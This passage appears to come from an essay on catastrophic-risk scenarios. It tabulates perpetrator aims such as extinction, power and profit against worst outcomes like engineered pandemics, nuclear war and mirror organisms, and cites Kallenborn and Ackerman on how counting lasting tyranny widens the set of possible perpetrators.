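| Extinction | Extinction | An engineered disease or deliberate heating, followed by attacks on survivors | The attacker would have to avoid detection, outlast society and reach isolated communities |
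| Mass death | Civilizational devastation, with some risk of later extinction | An engineered disease spreads far beyond its target | Nobody has a motive to pursue the people who escape |
| Victory or power | Billions dead from famine, or lasting tyranny | A nuclear war, or complete control by one group | Some regions could still grow food, and most rulers want subjects |
| Profit or discovery | Lethal infection of people, animals and plants on an unprecedented scale | Someone creates an organism like a mirror bacterium | Unknown, because no such organism exists |

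A milder aim doesn't always mean a milder worst case. A company that only wanted a new medicine could conceivably do more damage than a government at war, because the government's bombing ends when it runs out of bombs, while harm the company started by accident might keep spreading. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that counting lasting tyranny as an existential catastrophe greatly increases the number of possible perpetrators, since far more people have wanted to rule the world than to kill everyone in it.
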